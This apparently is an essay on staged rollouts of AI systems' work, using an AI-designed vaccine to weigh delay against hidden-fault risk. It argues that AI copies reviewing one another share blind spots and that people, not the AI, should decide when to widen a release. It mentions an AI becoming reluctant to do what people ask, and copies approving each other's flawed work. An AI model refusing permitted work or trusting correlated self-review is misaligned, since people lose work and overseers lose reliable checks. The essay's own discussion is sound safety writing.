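An AI that shares human values and understands that harm can be delayed might itself ask for a staged rollout. In the discussion of *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, its author suggests that an AI aware of its own limits might become risk-averse and reluctant to do some of what people ask. A reader adds that the universe might last a trillion years, so an AI would gain almost nothing by building a smarter successor 1,000 years sooner.

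That argument doesn't help people who are dying now. Suppose an AI has designed a vaccine for a billion people, with a small chance that the vaccine will kill one recipient in 100 a year later, or 10 million in all. A year-long stage would reveal the fault, but people would keep dying of the disease in the meantime.

If the disease kills 10,000 people a day, waiting leads to 3.65 million deaths and is worthwhile only if the chance of the fault is above 3.65 / 10, or about 37%. A well-meaning AI would probably favor releasing the vaccine immediately, and it could be right. If the disease kills ten people a day, waiting leads to 3,650 deaths and is worthwhile if the chance of the fault is above about 1 in 2,700.

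The AI therefore needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, and its estimate can be far too low if the copies reviewing its work share blind spots. Suppose 10% of its designs have a fatal fault, and a review finds 90% of those faults. Three copies of the AI review the vaccine and approve it. If they make mistakes independently, the chance of a fatal fault is about 1 in 9,000. If they all overlook the same faults, the extra reviews add nothing and the chance is about 1 in 91. In that second case, an AI that assumed independence would release the vaccine against the milder disease immediately, when it should have waited.

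Having a different model review the vaccine would help somewhat, although Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors. Blind spots could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expects aligned AI systems to design and align their successors, but even an aligned AI can't correct a mistake it doesn't notice. Testing the vaccine on a small group of patients is a better check, because the vaccine's effect on them doesn't depend on what the AI believes.

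Vaccinating some people first is an option between immediate release and a year's wait. If 100 million of the billion people face 90% of the risk from the disease, starting with them would prevent most of the deaths and reduce the worst-case loss from 10 million to one million. That may still exceed any acceptable cap on exposure, in which case the first group has to be smaller.

A developer may train a cautious AI to be less cautious, as Doctronic's co-founder said the company could do with its prescription AI. Another reader of the essay expects people to become less careful with each year without a disaster. A company with less cautious rivals could easily mistake useful caution for a fault.

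An AI can help plan its own stages, for example by suggesting harms that people haven't considered, but people should decide when to widen a release. No committee could review a new version every hour, so before a takeoff begins, people should set a default that a new version stays with the group that already has it until they approve wider use.
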